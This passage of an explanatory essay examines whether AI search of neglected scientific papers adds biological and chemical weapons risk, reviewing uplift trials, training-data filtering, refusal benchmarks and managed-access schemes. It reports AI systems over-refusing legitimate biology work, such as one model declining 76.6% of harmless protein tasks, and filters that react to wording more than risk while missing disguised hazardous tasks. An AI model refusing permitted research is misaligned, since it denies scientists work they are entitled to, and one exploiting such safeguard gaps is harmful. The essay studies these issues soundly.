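International rules are weaker. The Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from developing biological weapons, but it does not regulate what journals publish. In 2022, the WHO issued a framework for the responsible use of the life sciences, but governments do not have to adopt it.

A country can also try to use its export laws to control publication, as the Netherlands did in the bird flu case. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*. He got one, but his institution challenged the requirement in court and lost in 2013. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether a scientist needs permission to send a paper abroad. Under such a rule, one government could delay a paper in an international journal that others wanted to see.

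### Why journals get involved too late

By the time a journal receives a manuscript, the experiment is finished, and colleagues, funders and reviewers may already know the results. Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, about three months before NSABB recommended removing details from his paper. Today authors can also post a preprint before any journal sees the work.

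Earlier review gives people more options, because a funder can suggest a safer experiment or refuse to fund a risky one, while an editor can only decide what to do with the results. A casebook on managing research risks from the security organisation NTI (2023) reflects this range of options, with only two of its eight case studies concerning scientific journals. The others include a university biosafety office, a student engineering competition and a national genome institute.

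But early review is limited because scientists cannot always predict what they will find. Arnon's team made its discovery in a sample from a sick baby, not in a project to create a dangerous toxin. To deal with such surprises, the 2026 policy requires researchers to stop work and notify their funders if a project becomes dangerous. Journals are still useful as a last check, particularly for private research that no funding agency has reviewed.

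### Why redaction is hard to sustain

If editors remove details from a paper, defenders may still need them. Sharing the details with more people makes them more useful but also more likely to leak. Suppose that 100 laboratories receive a withheld result, and that each has a chance of one in 1,000 of leaking it in any year, independently of the others. The chance that it is still secret after ten years is

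$$0.999^{100 \times 10} \approx 37\%.$$

With only ten laboratories, the chance is about 90%. That would protect the details better, but many people with a good reason to see them couldn't. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out anyone who discovers the same thing independently, as happened with the hydrogen bomb article. Redaction therefore makes most sense for details that few defenders need, or for a period while defenders prepare.

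Supporters of openness sometimes overlook that publishing a weakness helps defenders only if they act on it. If regulators had ignored the milk paper, an attacker could have learned from it while the public gained nothing. The bird flu papers had a clearer use, because laboratories were already monitoring wild viruses and could compare new samples with the published results. Whether publication does more good than harm depends on who is ready to use the information, and editors can't always tell.

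### Papers already in print

Most of the safeguards described here depend on someone still controlling the research. A funder can withhold money, and an editor can refuse a manuscript. For a paper from the 1960s, the grant has ended, the authors may be dead, and hundreds of libraries may hold copies. The 2026 policy sets conditions for proposed and ongoing research but has no procedure for reviewing papers already in print.

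Finding and withdrawing hazardous papers that have already been published would be hard. The literature is too large for people to check by hand, and a central list of the hazards they found would itself be dangerous. A hazardous paper whose results are correct doesn't fit the usual grounds for retraction. Even if a journal withdrew one, other copies would remain, and the retraction notice would draw attention to it.

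After the anthrax attacks, the US government removed more than 6,000 of its own old technical reports from public release. It could do this because it controlled their distribution, but it could not recall every copy people already had. It has no similar control over articles in thousands of private and foreign journals.

An old paper may also have become more dangerous since it was published. An editor in 1965 could reasonably have approved a result that nobody then had the equipment to misuse. If that equipment later became cheap, no rule required anyone to look at the paper again and decide whether it should stay easy to find. Some of these papers may have caused no harm only because few people knew about them.

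## How much danger does AI add by making hazardous literature easier to find?

If an old paper has caused no harm only because few people knew about it, better search removes the main barrier to its misuse. Nobody knows how many such papers exist, but each premise of the general argument can be examined separately, and several trials have measured how much AI helps people with related tasks.

### Information hazards and attention hazards

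In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A forgotten method that does not work falls outside this definition, although it might still injure the person who tries it.

The hazard may be specific data, such as a blueprint, or a general idea whose details a skilled person could work out. Bostrom also described attention hazards, which arise when somebody draws attention to information that was already available. There are so many ways to do harm that a malicious person faces "a vast search task" in choosing one. Anyone who points out the most promising methods shortens that search, even if every fact is already in a library.

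An attention hazard can arise without any technical content. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two historical examples. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan took this as a sign that such weapons were useful and began to develop them. Decades later, American worries about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme.

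Attempts to hide information can have the same effect, because they suggest that it is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it.

In all these cases, somebody drew attention to the subject in public. A research agent could instead read thousands of papers and privately tell one user which ones matter. Other people would have no warning, and defenders would not learn which papers to worry about.

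### The argument that obscurity protects

The case for worrying about AI search rests on four premises:

1. Some published results could help a person cause serious harm, and few people know about them.
2. It takes expertise to find such a result and recognise what it could do.
3. Few of the people who want to cause mass harm have that expertise.
4. AI can supply the expertise to anyone who asks.

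If all four are true, AI lets more malicious people find a hazardous result, even though it reveals nothing secret.

Lewis and colleagues support the second and third premises. They argue that there is less reason to hide an easily rediscovered result if the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, because they probably know it already, but that publicising it can be dangerous if the likely attackers are numerous and unskilled, because many would never have found it. Lewis and colleagues accept "security by obscurity", such as not advertising how someone could misuse a discovery, as one possible safeguard. But they warn, writing several years before research agents existed, that it might not survive "a more accessible scientific literature".

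GPT-5 has found old solutions to Erdős's problems, which somewhat supports the fourth premise, since nothing about that ability limits it to mathematics. However, those searches began with precise questions, and a malicious beginner may not know what to ask.

A hazardous paper adds danger only if it gives an attacker something that better-known sources do not, because an attacker needs only one workable method. Lewis and colleagues compare a harmful project to a puzzle in which the most dangerous piece is the hardest to find. A forgotten paper that solves the hardest part of the problem could add a lot of danger, while one that offers a fifth way to do something easy would add very little. The first premise is hard to assess because there is no public evidence of how many forgotten papers solve the hardest part.

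### Who would gain from better search?

A common reply is that determined groups can already search this literature. A government weapons programme can hire specialists who read several languages and know their field's old literature. AI may save these specialists time, but it probably does not give them a new ability.

This reply hardly applies to individuals and small groups, who cannot hire a team of specialists. They could gain the most from AI search but are the least likely to be able to use what they find. Whether AI search is dangerous therefore depends partly on people who have enough training to act on a result but lack the time or range of knowledge to find it.

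Such people do use AI. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Anthropic's model Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic blocked the activity. These cases show that the people whose requests cause concern are not all beginners. They do not by themselves show that anyone intended harm, because the same kind of research can have a legitimate purpose.

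The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large international group of experts, describes a continuing debate among experts over whether AI will mainly make skilled attackers more efficient or mainly help people with little knowledge. The two possibilities require different tests, and most published trials have studied beginners.

### Do the practical obstacles remain?

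The methods in old, neglected papers may be wrong, and other researchers may never have tested them. A scientist who suspects an error can write to the authors or ask a colleague, but someone planning an attack can hardly do that without arousing suspicion. Each failed attempt also uses up time and materials.

This protects people only as long as attackers cannot tell good methods from bad ones. AI developers have begun to test a related skill, predicting which hypotheses an experiment will support. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) describes an OpenAI test that used 21 results seven academics had not yet shared publicly, so the model could not have read the answers. The test was small and covered ordinary research, but a model that does well at it could also help someone judge which old papers to believe.

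A correct method may still be hard to carry out. Written instructions seldom include everything a person needs. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and which a search engine cannot find if nobody has written it down. Lewis and colleagues suggest that tacit knowledge may be an important barrier to misuse, because scientists rarely put it in their papers.

Scientists at SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, think many people overestimate this barrier. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the term "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. People can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks, as many thousands of students do every year. Learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes can take years. Jia and colleagues accept that this kind of expert judgment is a real barrier,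 but they do not think a lack of laboratory experience is enough to keep the public safe.

Their argument is convincing about basic skills, but it leaves open how much expert judgment a harmful project would need, which probably varies a good deal between projects. There are good reasons not to publish a detailed answer, so outsiders cannot easily check either side's estimate.

Equipment and controlled materials are a separate obstacle, since a person can understand a procedure and still be unable to get what it requires. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions experts who think this still poses a serious challenge for beginners. It also says that AI can give guidance on technical and regulatory obstacles, so AI may help with some of the obstacles that remain after a successful search.

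### What if AI improves only one step?

A simple calculation shows why these obstacles matter so much. Suppose that a malicious person has to find a hazardous result, judge correctly that it is usable, and carry it out. The chance of success is

$$P = p_{\text{find}} \times p_{\text{judge}} \times p_{\text{carry out}},$$

where each probability assumes that the person has completed the earlier steps. The numbers in the table are invented.

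| What AI improves | Finding | Judging | Carrying out | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Finding | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0045 |
| Finding and judging | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.0081 |
| Finding and carrying out | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.0135 |
| All three | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.0243 |

Much better search alone raises the chance of success from one in 1,000 to 4.5 in 1,000. Even perfect search could raise it only to five in 1,000, because the person already had a 20% chance of finding the result. The last step has far more room for improvement because its chance of success is only 1%. Raising that to 3% would triple the overall chance, whatever the chances at the other steps.

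People can accept the figures in this table and still disagree about how much danger AI adds. A sceptic will point out that 99.55% of attempts still fail when AI improves only the search. Someone more worried will reply that a small chance matters if many people try and one success could kill thousands. If 100 people each make an independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% at the success rate in the first row and 36% at the rate in the second.

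However, the second row probably exaggerates the effect of better search. It assumes that the people who succeed in finding the result only because of AI are as skilled as those who would have found it anyway. Suppose instead that they have only a 0.1% chance of carrying it out. The overall chance is then

$$0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.01 + 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.001 = 0.00135,$$

which is an increase of 35% rather than 350%. If AI also teaches these people practical skills, much of that difference disappears. How much danger better search adds therefore depends heavily on how much AI helps with laboratory work, and researchers have begun to measure that directly.

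### Tests of planning and advice

An uplift study compares how well people do a task with an AI system and with the tools they already had, usually the internet. The early studies found little uplift.

The research organisation RAND ran one of the first tests of whether language models help people plan biological attacks. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked about a dozen small teams of experts to act as malicious groups and plan a hypothetical attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a language model. RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk". Mouton and colleagues warned that the results were sensitive to who was on each team, which is a serious limitation with so few teams.

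OpenAI published its own trial of 100 participants the same year, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. People with access to GPT-4 did slightly better than those with only the internet, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

Both results are now mainly of historical interest because the models have improved so much. By 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems, even though the experts answered questions in their own specialities. A written test like this shows that a model has useful knowledge, but not that a beginner could get that knowledge from the model and apply it.

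Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested this with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had backgrounds outside science and engineering. They answered written questions, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most did a single long computer task, either with or without AI. The study used eight sets of tasks, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest.

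Overall accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to more than 17% with it. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5. On three of the four sets with expert scores, beginners with AI did better than experts who had only the internet.

The comparison with experts is weaker than it sounds, because it rests on the answers of ten beginners and the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Some participants also had experience testing language models. But the overall gain is large, and it may underestimate what AI could add, because models working alone often scored higher than the people using them. The participants worked only on paper or on a computer, so the results don't directly show whether they could have done anything in a laboratory.

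### A trial in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest public trial to include practical laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 beginners to use either the internet alone or the internet with leading AI models. The participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, working without a teacher on five harmless tasks that stood in for more worrying ones.

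The main measure was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This is no evidence that AI helped, but nine successes in total are too few to be good evidence that it didn't. The researchers calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without, so the work was much harder than expected with or without AI.

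Other results suggest a modest benefit. People with AI had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks and tended to get further in each one. When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have been a small disadvantage or a considerable advantage, but a tenfold improvement is very unlikely for these models and users.

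These results give some support to both sides of the argument about tacit knowledge. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show movements that are hard to describe in words. But more than half of the people without AI succeeded at one task that the researchers had expected to be difficult because it relied on tacit knowledge.

A later analysis suggests that a lack of manual skill was only part of the problem. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' laboratory notes and conversations with the models. They found that the models had often given wrong advice, so some people who seemed to have failed at the practical work had started from a faulty plan. These people might still have failed with a correct plan. But models from 2026 no longer make several of these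 mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so a repeat of the trial could well find more uplift.

Newer tests show both progress and continuing weaknesses. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found models better at answering biology questions but still struggling to complete a whole design task. In November 2026, OpenAI published *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, a set of 100 tasks that require a model to interpret raw data from routine experiments. GPT-6 Astra did better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, though OpenAI describes areas where models still fall short.

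The trial also left out some obstacles a real attacker would face. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project or hide what they were doing. But the participants could use AI only during the sessions, and four hours of training may not have taught them to use it well. A more experienced user with a newer model might have gained much more.

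### How developers and governments rate the risk

AI companies use tests like these to decide how carefully to release a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the decisions that three of them made in 2025:

- OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 Thinking as having "High capability" in biology and chemistry, a level for models that could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm".
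- Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, the first time it had used that level.
- Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an early warning for chemical and biological risk, which led the company to add protections.

OpenAI and Anthropic both said they gave their ratings as a precaution, because they lacked definitive evidence of the danger but could not rule it out. None of these ratings means that a company had shown its model could help someone build a weapon. Anthropic did find, in a small trial, that beginners planned how to acquire a biological weapon much better with its model than with the internet alone. The ratings are more than a year old and concern weaker models than those now in use.

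The report concludes that recent studies suggest AI gives substantially more help with weapons development than the internet does, but that larger studies need to confirm this. It adds that the effect on overall risk remains very uncertain. Chemical weapons have had less attention than biological ones, so there is even less evidence about how much AI helps with forgotten chemistry.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a recent international consensus among experts that AI is lowering the expertise needed to misuse biology. In October 2026, Ken McCallum, head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. But MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that quite a few scientists think existing precautions are sufficient.

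These views are closer than they may appear. AI could lower the expertise needed for misuse and the total risk could still be small, if a lack of expertise was not the only thing stopping people. Existing precautions could also be sufficient for today's models but fail with later ones. The sceptics are right that no public trial has shown beginners completing anything like a whole weapons project with AI. But the best laboratory evidence concerns models from mid-2025, and at least one reason for its disappointing results has since weakened, as those who worry more correctly point out.

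Better public evidence will arrive slowly. A realistic test could break the law or an international treaty, so researchers usually substitute harmless tasks. Governments and companies keep some results secret. Publishing the others creates an attention hazard, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledged about their own study. They published the overall results but left out operational details, arguing that concealing the overall results would make it harder to prepare. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews this research, focusing on the gap between what the tests measure and the actual risk.

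### Has anyone tested the recovery of forgotten papers?

None of these studies was designed to measure how much AI helps people find neglected hazardous papers. The planning exercises combined search with reasoning and writing. The written tests counted correct answers, whether they came from an obscure article, a standard textbook or a model's memory. In the laboratory trial, the AI could help at any stage, from choosing an approach to interpreting a failed experiment. A large uplift in such a study could therefore come entirely from good general advice.

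Zhang and colleagues came closest, largely by accident. For one of their eight sets of tasks, they gave every participant the key paper at the start, and this was the only set in which AI brought no improvement. People with AI scored an average of 0.534 and people without it 0.582, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers suggest that providing the paper had changed the task from searching to reading.

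If they are right, much of AI's help would otherwise have come from finding the paper, which would support the view that obscurity protects against misuse. But the researchers also mistakenly omitted a required part of the instructions from the human participants' version, and some models refused to help. Either problem could have reduced the benefit of AI. The other sets also differed in subject and format, so the study cannot show what would have happened on this set without the paper.

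The UK AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether agents can re-create specialised software when its developers have published only some of the details. The test is relevant to whether withholding information helps, but the agents start with a description of the tool, so they do not have to discover that it exists.

To measure how much AI helps by finding papers, researchers could choose harmless findings that almost nobody cites, write a practical problem that each one solves, and randomly give participants the paper, AI, both or neither. Suppose the problem was solved by 10% of people with neither, 40% with only AI, 35% with only the paper and 45% with both. AI would add 30 percentage points when people had to find the paper but only 10 when they already had it, so about 20 points of the gain would come from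 finding it.

Such a trial would need no dangerous material, and it would also measure how much AI helps people recover useful neglected findings. The result may not fully apply to hazardous papers, because a model may refuse to search for them.

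## Can access be limited without losing the benefits?

A model can prevent some misuse by refusing dangerous requests. Developers can also remove hazardous text from training data, check who is using a model, or keep the most sensitive data from the public. Libraries and journals can restrict the copies of old papers they control. All of these limits can also block legitimate research, mostly in biology and chemistry, where scientists have already used AI to find promising uses for old drugs.

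### Removing hazardous text from training data

A model can't recall what it never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

The filter first looked for terms associated with biological threats. In the strict version, the researchers removed every document that contained at least two of them, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a milder version, used only for the final stage, they then used a small language model to identify flagged documents that seemed harmless and kept those. The terms flagged 9.36% of the documents in that stage, but the researchers removed only 4.96%, because the model classified nearly half of the flagged documents as harmless.

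The researchers tested the models with questions on biology that is related to threats but not dangerous in itself. Standard multiple-choice scores exaggerated what the models knew, because always choosing the longest answer gave 46% correct, compared with 25% for guessing. In a harder format, where a model had to rate each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no apparent overall loss of ability outside biology.

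Anthropic tried a broader filter that also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction, because they count only the part of the score above the 25% that guessing gives:

$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{2.9}{8.7} \approx 33\%.$$

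The unfiltered model had little knowledge to begin with, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work on a much more capable model. The filter caused no significant loss on tests of general knowledge, science, code, mathematics or prose. Stricter settings mainly reduced the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology.

Filters are also hard to evaluate without training a model. Chen and colleagues compared several ways of recognising harmful documents, and the one that did best on examples written by AI did not help on real training text. Adding it to their chosen filter slightly raised the trained model's score on hazardous questions.

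Some developers of open models support filtering. EleutherAI, a non-profit that took part in the 2025 study, argues in its *Deep Ignorance* post that removing worrying data should be the first step in preventing dangerous abilities, and complains that companies do not describe how they filter. OpenAI has said that it removed hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of an open model. But Stella Biderman, one of the study's researchers, called AI companies "incredibly secretive" in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Without details of the filtering, outsiders can't tell how much useful science the companies also removed.

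Filtering training data matters less for neglected papers, because AI systems mostly find them by searching, and filtering does not control what a model reads while in use. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train its model on filtered text and keep sensitive knowledge in a separate database for trusted users.

### Refusals and monitoring

Companies train their models to decline dangerous requests. Many also run classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. When a classifier detects a problem, the company can block the request or pass it to a less capable model.

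Three tests from 2026 measured how often these safeguards stop legitimate science. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes 542 questions written by 15 specialists. Models should answer 144 for everyone, 149 only for vetted researchers, and 249 for nobody. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave models the same protein-design tasks with targets at three levels of risk, the lowest being ordinary human proteins. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tested agents on analyses adapted from published research.

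| Test | Harmless requests | Systems tested | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | 144 biology questions | 52 | 0–25% |
| Weidener and colleagues | 47 tasks with human proteins | 19 | 0–91.5% |
| LatchBio | 61 research analyses | 16 | 7–74% |

The rates differ partly because SecureBio asked questions a student might ask, while the other two tests used professional tasks. SecureBio found that almost every model answered almost every harmless question, and that most of the harmless questions they refused were close to dangerous subjects. People who work on viruses may therefore encounter these safeguards every day, while those who use AI to learn biology will seldom notice them.

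A model can refuse more dangerous requests without refusing many more harmless ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that a model refused 64.6% of SecureBio's dangerous questions, the second-highest share among 13 models, and still answered 97.2% of the harmless ones.

To measure how well each model distinguishes between levels of risk, Weidener and colleagues subtracted the share of harmless requests it refused from the share of high-risk requests it refused. Grok 4.20 refused 81.7% of high-risk requests and 3.0% of harmless ones, for a score of 0.787. Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 0.234 because it refused every high-risk request but also 76.6% of the harmless ones. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, also refused every high-risk request but only 33.3% of the harmless ones, so the newer version blocked more harmless requests without stopping any more of the risky ones. A weakness of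 this score is that it counts every refusal of a high-risk request as correct, although those requests described research that could be legitimate. Newer models have since replaced all three models.

LatchBio also wrote 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. Nearly every system refused these less often than it refused the legitimate analyses. Systems that refused many tasks of one kind also refused many of the other, which suggests that the safeguards were reacting more to the wording of a request than to its risk. With GPT-5.5, an automatic filter blocked 40% of the legitimate tasks, while the model itself declined 4%.

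Wrong refusals are especially costly for research agents. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), the paper behind LatchBio's results, points out that a refusal at any step can make a whole task fail. If an agent takes 20 steps and has an independent 5% chance of a wrong refusal at each, its chance of finishing is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\%.$$

A search for neglected findings may involve reading hundreds of papers, so even a low rate of wrong refusals could end it early or leave gaps in the results.

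When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it accepted a large loss of usefulness in biology to limit misuse. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company at first blocked almost all biology requests and sent them to the less capable Opus 5. It did so because it thought Fable 5 could significantly help a malicious user, and because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. An update in August reduced these diversions by about 85% in the company's tests, but Fable 5 still did not handle requests on virology, toxicology or molecular design.

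An example from Anthropic shows why it is hard to decide which research to restrict. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier could reasonably label that work as research on a poison or on a medicine.

A company that monitors its users can consider evidence that no single request contains. According to an NBC News report quoted by Common Dreams, Anthropic suspected that the users in the five cases of worrying biological research it reported in September 2026 had links to the government or military of a country it had banned, were hiding their identity and location, or both. But monitoring requires a company to examine what its users ask, which scientists with unpublished ideas may dislike, as the dispute over the CRISPR-like enzymes suggests.

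### Managed access for checked researchers

Companies can relax their safeguards for people they have vetted. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends stricter conditions for riskier tools and argues that managed access also makes it easier to oversee how people use the tools.

OpenAI had several programmes of this kind in 2026. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a specialised model in April, and eligible organisations worldwide have been able to use it since September. Under *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, organisations can use the company's ordinary models for legitimate biology if they explain who they are and what they plan to do. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (Buntz, 2026) describes a third programme, which sponsors access for outside developers who build tools for pandemic preparedness.

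Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser safeguards for biology. Researchers can apply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page.

Managed access is better than blocking a whole subject, because most people who ask about viruses or toxins have good reasons. But neither company seems to have published how many applicants it accepts, how long they wait, or how often an approved user causes concern, so it is hard to tell how much research these programmes have made possible or how much misuse they have prevented.

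Some researchers are unhappy with the arrangement. A subscriber who uses OpenAI's models for genomics and teaching complains in a post on the company's forum, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, that the system withheld an answer and suggested applying for trusted access. The subscriber had reported a similar problem a year earlier. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

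### Researchers without well-known institutions

Checking institutions is easier than checking individuals, but it favours people who already have advantages. OpenAI's special programme is for selected institutions with service agreements, and the company considers their biosafety and security controls. A small hospital may have neither a service agreement nor a biosafety office. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* limits a team plan to principal investigators at academic or non-profit institutions and the researchers in their laboratories, although any researcher can apply for project credits.

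A high overall approval rate can hide this problem. Suppose 10,000 honest researchers apply, 9,000 of them from well-known institutions. If the company approves 99% of that group and 59% of the other 1,000, it approves 95% of all applicants. But it wrongly rejects 90 people from the first group and 410 from the second, so the researchers outside well-known institutions are a tenth of the applicants and receive 82% of the wrong rejections. These numbers are invented, but companies could publish the real ones.

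Limits on access may disadvantage the people who most need the help. *When AI safety blocks vaccine research* describes asking three AI systems to help design a Lassa fever vaccine in response to a call from the Nigerian government. It describes safeguards as important but raises the question of what should happen when they restrict work meant to prevent disease. Local researchers may also be better able to recognise a useful finding in a regional journal or thesis that scientists elsewhere have missed.

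A researcher's location can matter even more than their institution. Anthropic does not allow people in a few regions, including China, Iran and Russia, to use its models, so an honest researcher there may have no access programme to apply to.

Companies could make the checks fairer by accepting other evidence, such as a publication record or a letter from a biosafety officer at a partner institution. They could also approve a single project instead of a whole laboratory, and let rejected applicants appeal. This would take staff time, but a company that can afford to build these models can presumably pay people to read applications. More flexible checks would probably also be easier for dishonest applicants to pass.

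### Models that anyone can download

Refusals, monitoring and managed access work best when the developer runs the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone can run a copy. The developer then can't see what people ask, close an account or recall the copies.

Open-weight models also have benefits, among which O'Brien and colleagues mention transparency, research and a wider distribution of power. An archive can use an open model on documents that it is not allowed to send to a company, and a researcher can still use one after a company has rejected their application for access.

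The best open-weight model in SecureBio's test refused fewer than half of the dangerous questions. SecureBio estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead in ability, and argues that closed models' safeguards offer little practical security if capable, permissive open models are freely available. This is a strong argument against relying on refusals in the long run. But the most capable closed models may still be the first to gain dangerous new abilities, and a delay of a few months can help if governments and laboratories use it to prepare.

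Open-weight models also strengthen the case for filtering, since the developer has to build in any protection before release. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, filtering was harder to undo than safeguards added after training. However, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues found that filtering was only moderately effective, and not durable, in specialised protein models.

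### Limiting the most sensitive data

Limits on data could affect open and closed models alike, because nobody can train a model on data they can't get. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) proposes sorting biological data into Biosecurity Data Levels, with stricter controls for more dangerous data. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares this proposal with NTI's framework and finds the two complementary, since the proposal limits access to data and NTI's framework limits access to tools.

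EBRC (2026), a US consortium for engineering biology, warns in a memo on federal data that combining low-risk records could reveal something about a pathogen that no single database does. It concludes that managed access would let the government combine and share more data safely. On this view, without controls, agencies may keep their data apart, which would make useful connections harder to find as well as dangerous ones.

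The main worry about such controls is delay. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) praises both proposals but asks how the data levels would have worked early in the pandemic. In January 2020, scientists put the genome of the new virus online, and vaccine developers started work within days. Requiring each laboratory to apply for access first could have led to more deaths. Any such system therefore needs a way to release data quickly in an emergency, when officials know least about how dangerous the data are.

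Jaime Yassif of NTI writes that it is still an open question whether controls should cover only data linked to human pathogens or a much broader range. A narrow rule would leave most biology open but might miss something important, while a broad one would make scientists apply for access to more of the data they use in ordinary research. Yassif favours managing access to the very large datasets that scientists will produce in the coming years. That is more practical than trying to withdraw old data, but it would not restrict data already in libraries, such as a table they have held since 1960.

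### What libraries and journals can do about old papers

There seems to be no widely accepted standard for how libraries, databases or journals should handle a hazardous paper that is already in print. Libraries decide whether to scan a thesis and who can see the scan. Database operators decide what their search covers and whether users can download the contents in bulk. Journals can correct or retract a paper.

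A library's choices have the most effect before a document goes online. If the only copy of a thesis is in a basement, the library can still ask a specialist about it or let people read it only on request. Once thousands of people can download the text, removing it achieves much less.

Checking every document before scanning it would be a mistake, because few librarians could judge the risk and the delay would keep many useful findings out of reach. Limits on bulk downloads also hinder useful research, because researchers need large collections of papers to find things like harmful drug interactions. It would be more reasonable to require libraries to give people a private way to report concerns, have a specialist assess them, and keep the decisions confidential.

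Someone who comes across a hazardous paper while using an AI tool has little guidance either. The closest examples come from researchers who build safety tests. *ABC-Bench* (2026) left out one sensitive task and acknowledged that publishing the rest could create an attention hazard. Weidener and colleagues withheld 15 requests that any model should refuse, but published their digital fingerprints so that researchers who obtain the text through approved channels can check that it is genuine. SecureBio shares its questions only with AI developers and verified researchers.

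These examples suggest that someone who makes such a find should stop and not ask the tool to explain, complete or combine the material. They should not post it, even as a warning about AI, or send it to colleagues for their opinion. They can describe the concern to their institution's biosafety officer, only in general terms, and ask how to pass on the details securely. Someone without an institution could contact the responsible national authority in the same way. If the AI tool itself did something it shouldn't have, they should tell its developer too.

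Many alarming finds will turn out to be harmless, wrong or already well known, which is a good reason to have a specialist assess them before anyone else hears about them. If the concern is real, the specialist may be able to warn the people who need to act without telling them everything. Teams that use AI agents to search thousands of old papers should agree in advance who will see anything worrying, because the agents' notes could bring together previously scattered material.

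### Forgotten warnings and rules about topics

The simplest rule for an AI system is to block certain topics, such as toxicology, but forgotten safety warnings are often about those topics. A doctor who suspects that two common drugs are dangerous together needs to know how they harm the body, and a factory doctor may need an old report on a chemical that made workers ill. Both would use many of the same words as someone who wanted to hurt people. A filter that reacts mainly to wording, as LatchBio's results suggest many do, may well block both doctors.

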